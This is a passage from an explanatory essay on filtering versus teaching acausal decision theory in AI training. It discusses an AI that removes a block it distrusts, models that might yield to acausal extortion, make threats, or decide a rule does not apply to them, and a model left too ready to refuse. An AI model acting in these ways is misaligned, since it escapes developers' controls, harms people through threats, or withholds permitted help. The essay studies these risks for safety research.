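Acausal extortion looks more like toxicity in this respect. A threat from a distant agent uses the same words as a lesson on game theory, so a model that refused every prompt containing both "predict" and "punish" would also refuse harmless requests. Rathi and Radford also found that simple classifiers struggled to separate neurology from infectious disease using the filtered models' activations. They conclude that filtering doesn't allow fine control within the removed subject. A developer who removed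 all of acausal reasoning might therefore be able to train a model to avoid the whole subject, but not to cooperate with its copies while refusing extortion.

Refusing to comply with a threat is also harder than refusing to answer a question, which is all the medical test required. A model facing extortion has to keep working as though the threat had never been made, possibly after a long argument for giving in.

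### Testing knowledge and attitudes separately

The Decision Theory Benchmark (DTBench) measures what a model knows about decision theory separately from what it favours. A team at Redwood Research created it, and Caspar Oesterheld wrote most of the questions. It covers situations like Newcomb's problem, in which an agent's choice is evidence about what similar agents or good predictors will do.

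According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the benchmark has 537 multiple-choice questions. Of these, 407 test capability and have objectively correct answers. For instance, a model can work out what evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends in a given case even if it rejects EDT. Random guessing scores 40%. A second expert checked every answer, and the benchmark's developers believe a perfect reasoner would score close to 100%.

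The other 130 questions test attitudes, such as whether the model would take only the closed box in Newcomb's problem. These have no agreed right answers, so researchers record whether each reply fits EDT, causal decision theory (CDT), both or neither.

A developer who filtered out writing on acausal reasoning could use the capability questions to measure how much decision theory the model had lost, a loss that tests of general knowledge would mostly miss. The attitude questions could show whether the model's views had also changed. Neither set of questions would show what the model does when somebody threatens it, since a model can recommend one thing in a quiz and do another during a task.

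### How playing against copies changed Kimi's views

Nguyen, Oesterheld and Cooper worry that ordinary training will push AI systems towards CDT by accident. An August 2026 experiment showed that this can happen, at least in a very simple setting.

Researchers trained Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 to play prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. The payoffs were the same as in the game with the two sealed rooms, where a lone defector gets 2 points and the other player loses 1. In one version, Kimi was one of two vendors choosing whether to "hold" or "slash", and the prompt said that the other vendor was the same model reading the same sheet. Before training, Kimi first called "slash" the dominant strategy, but then reasoned that its copy would make the same choice as it did, and chose "hold".

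At each step of training, Kimi wrote 16 answers to each of 32 prompts. The training program graded every answer by the average points it would earn against the other 15 answers to the same prompt. It then made answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

This method always favours defection. Suppose that k of the n answers in a group cooperate. Then

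grade of a cooperating answer = [(k − 1) − (n − k)] ÷ (n − 1) = (2k − n − 1) ÷ (n − 1)

grade of a defecting answer = 2k ÷ (n − 1).

In a group of n answers, a defector's grade is higher than a cooperator's by (n + 1) ÷ (n − 1), however many of the others cooperate. For a group of 16, the difference is 17/15. If 12 answers cooperate and 4 defect, each cooperator gets about 0.47 and each defector gets 1.6. The average is 0.75, so the program makes cooperation less likely and defection more likely.

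The group's average is k/n, so it falls from 1 when everyone cooperates to 0 when everyone defects. The program never penalises this decline because it compares each answer only with others in the same group. When it grades one answer, the other 15 are already fixed, just as CDT treats the copy in the other room as fixed. A program that compared whole groups would reward cooperation instead.

Training converged after 70 steps. The researchers then asked Kimi 1,000 times, in the abstract, which decision theory was correct. It was 3.4 times as likely to choose CDT as before. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way, a net shift of 22, or about 32% of the answers that had originally agreed only with EDT.

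Nobody had removed any text about decision theory, and Kimi still had that knowledge after training. Mentioning LessWrong was enough to make Kimi use it again. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate with a copy, Kimi said yes in 18 of 20 samples after training and in none before. When asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same game, it said no in all 20 samples, both before and after. In its reasoning, it came to agree with LessWrong's case for cooperation.

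The change in Kimi's opinions may be shallower than it looks. Texts on decision theory associate defecting in this game with CDT, so a model trained to defect might start favouring CDT by association rather than because of its arguments. The program also subtracts the group's average from each score, so everyone gets zero whether all 16 cooperate or all 16 defect. An agent seeking a high training score would therefore gain nothing by cooperating, even if it reasoned acausally.

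The researchers claim only that the effect is possible. They chose a setting where it would be easy to observe, and they think companies are very unlikely to train models on games that directly mirror this one. Companies may do far more of other kinds of training with several agents, which might have a similar influence, but the pressure towards CDT could be much weaker and noisier. Training a model directly towards the attitudes its developers want might also easily override the effect. The researchers have no good estimate of the effect's size in real products. They suggest that one team try to produce it in realistic training while another tries to prevent it.

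Even so, the experiment raises a difficulty for developers who rely on removal. A filter controls which documents a model is trained on, but later training can change how the model responds to a threat without adding or removing any documents. It is unclear whether a shift towards CDT would make Kimi safer, since a CDT agent can ignore some distant threateners but not one like Bob.

The same researchers asked two other leading models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which decision theory they preferred, and each chose functional decision theory all 100 times. This is one of the "logical" theories, which Yudkowsky's Arbital entry suggests an AI might be safer never considering. A company following that suggestion would start with models that already favour one of these theories.

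### Teaching the subject instead

The main alternative to removal is to teach a model to reason well about acausal threats and to recognise when to stop pursuing a line of thought. Developers could write documents in which an AI works out that some distant agent might want to threaten it, sees why it shouldn't comply, and goes back to its job. Nguyen, Oesterheld and Cooper's plan to write good training data on decision theory would be a natural starting point.

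The good examples in Tice and colleagues' experiment had much the same structure. The AI in them often considered a harmful action before rejecting it, and these documents improved behaviour far more than filtering did. They also worked when the researchers added them late. A model trained on them only in the last 1% of pretraining had a misalignment rate of 15% after post-training, compared with 13% for a model trained on about ten times as many throughout pretraining. A developer could therefore train an existing model on such documents, whereas filtering properly requires pretraining a new one.

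Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, took a similar approach to harmful web pages. They had a language model rewrite many of the pages to include an explanation of the harm, instead of simply deleting them. One rewrite turned the caption of a postcard showing a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child. They also added dialogues in which an assistant refuses harmful requests. Together with filtering and warning tags, these changes cut the success rate of attempts to get harmful output from 38.8% to 8.4%. This result is for all the changes combined, so it doesn't show how much the rewriting contributed. The model also became somewhat too ready to refuse.

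A developer could treat Roko's post the same way, keeping the argument and adding the reasons most readers rejected it. The model would then have a defence when the argument appeared in a prompt.

The general idea of extortion is probably harmless without details of a particular agent. A model could therefore learn the idea and, separately, learn to stop and tell its supervisors when it notices that its reasoning has turned to a specific distant agent's demands. Training it to refuse such demands as well would cover the cases where it noticed too late.

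This resembles Yudkowsky's rule against thinking about aliens, except that the model would know why the rule exists. The AI that read *True Names* removed its block because it didn't trust the block. A model that understood the reason for the rule would have less reason to distrust it, though a very capable one might still decide that the rule didn't apply to its case.

Teaching has risks of its own:

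- **The lessons spread the idea.** Tice and colleagues found that stories about pleasant, virtuous AI characters worked much less well than short documents about the specific situations in the test. If the same is true here, general good character won't be enough, and the lessons will have to describe extortion in some detail. A model that remembers the threat but not the reply could be worse off than before.
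- **There is no agreed answer key.** Experts disagree about many of the cases, which is why DTBench doesn't score its attitude questions. A company could train a mistaken view into every copy of a model, including a poor definition of extortion, the kind of problem that led Kokotajlo's two AI systems to war.
- **A student could become a threatener.** Someone who understands exactly why a threat works is better placed to make one. So far the worry has been that the model will be in Alice's position, but good lessons in acausal reasoning could also prepare it for Bob's. Developers would have to train it not to make threats as well as not to give in to them.
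- **The lessons may not last.** Kimi's attitudes changed after 70 steps of training that never mentioned which theory was correct. Developers would need to test a model's response to threats after each round of training, just as they would need to check that removed knowledge hadn't returned.

Teaching also requires a model to follow the argument for refusing, which weaker models may be unable to do. Such a model may just learn to repeat the argument, and could then give in to a slightly different threat. Filtering doesn't require the model to understand anything, which is an advantage while the model is too weak to work out the idea of acausal extortion for itself.

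No published experiment seems to have compared the two approaches on acausal extortion, but Tice and colleagues have released the models needed for a first attempt. Their blocklist covered AI safety organisations and terms such as "superintelligence", so it probably removed much of the writing about Roko's basilisk by accident. Researchers could take the filtered and unfiltered models, train half the copies of each to resist threats, and then give every copy the same extortion argument in its prompt. If the filtered copies gave in more often than unfiltered copies with the same training, that would suggest that removing the knowledge had made them easier to extort. Models of this size may be too weak to follow the argument, so a convincing experiment would need larger ones.
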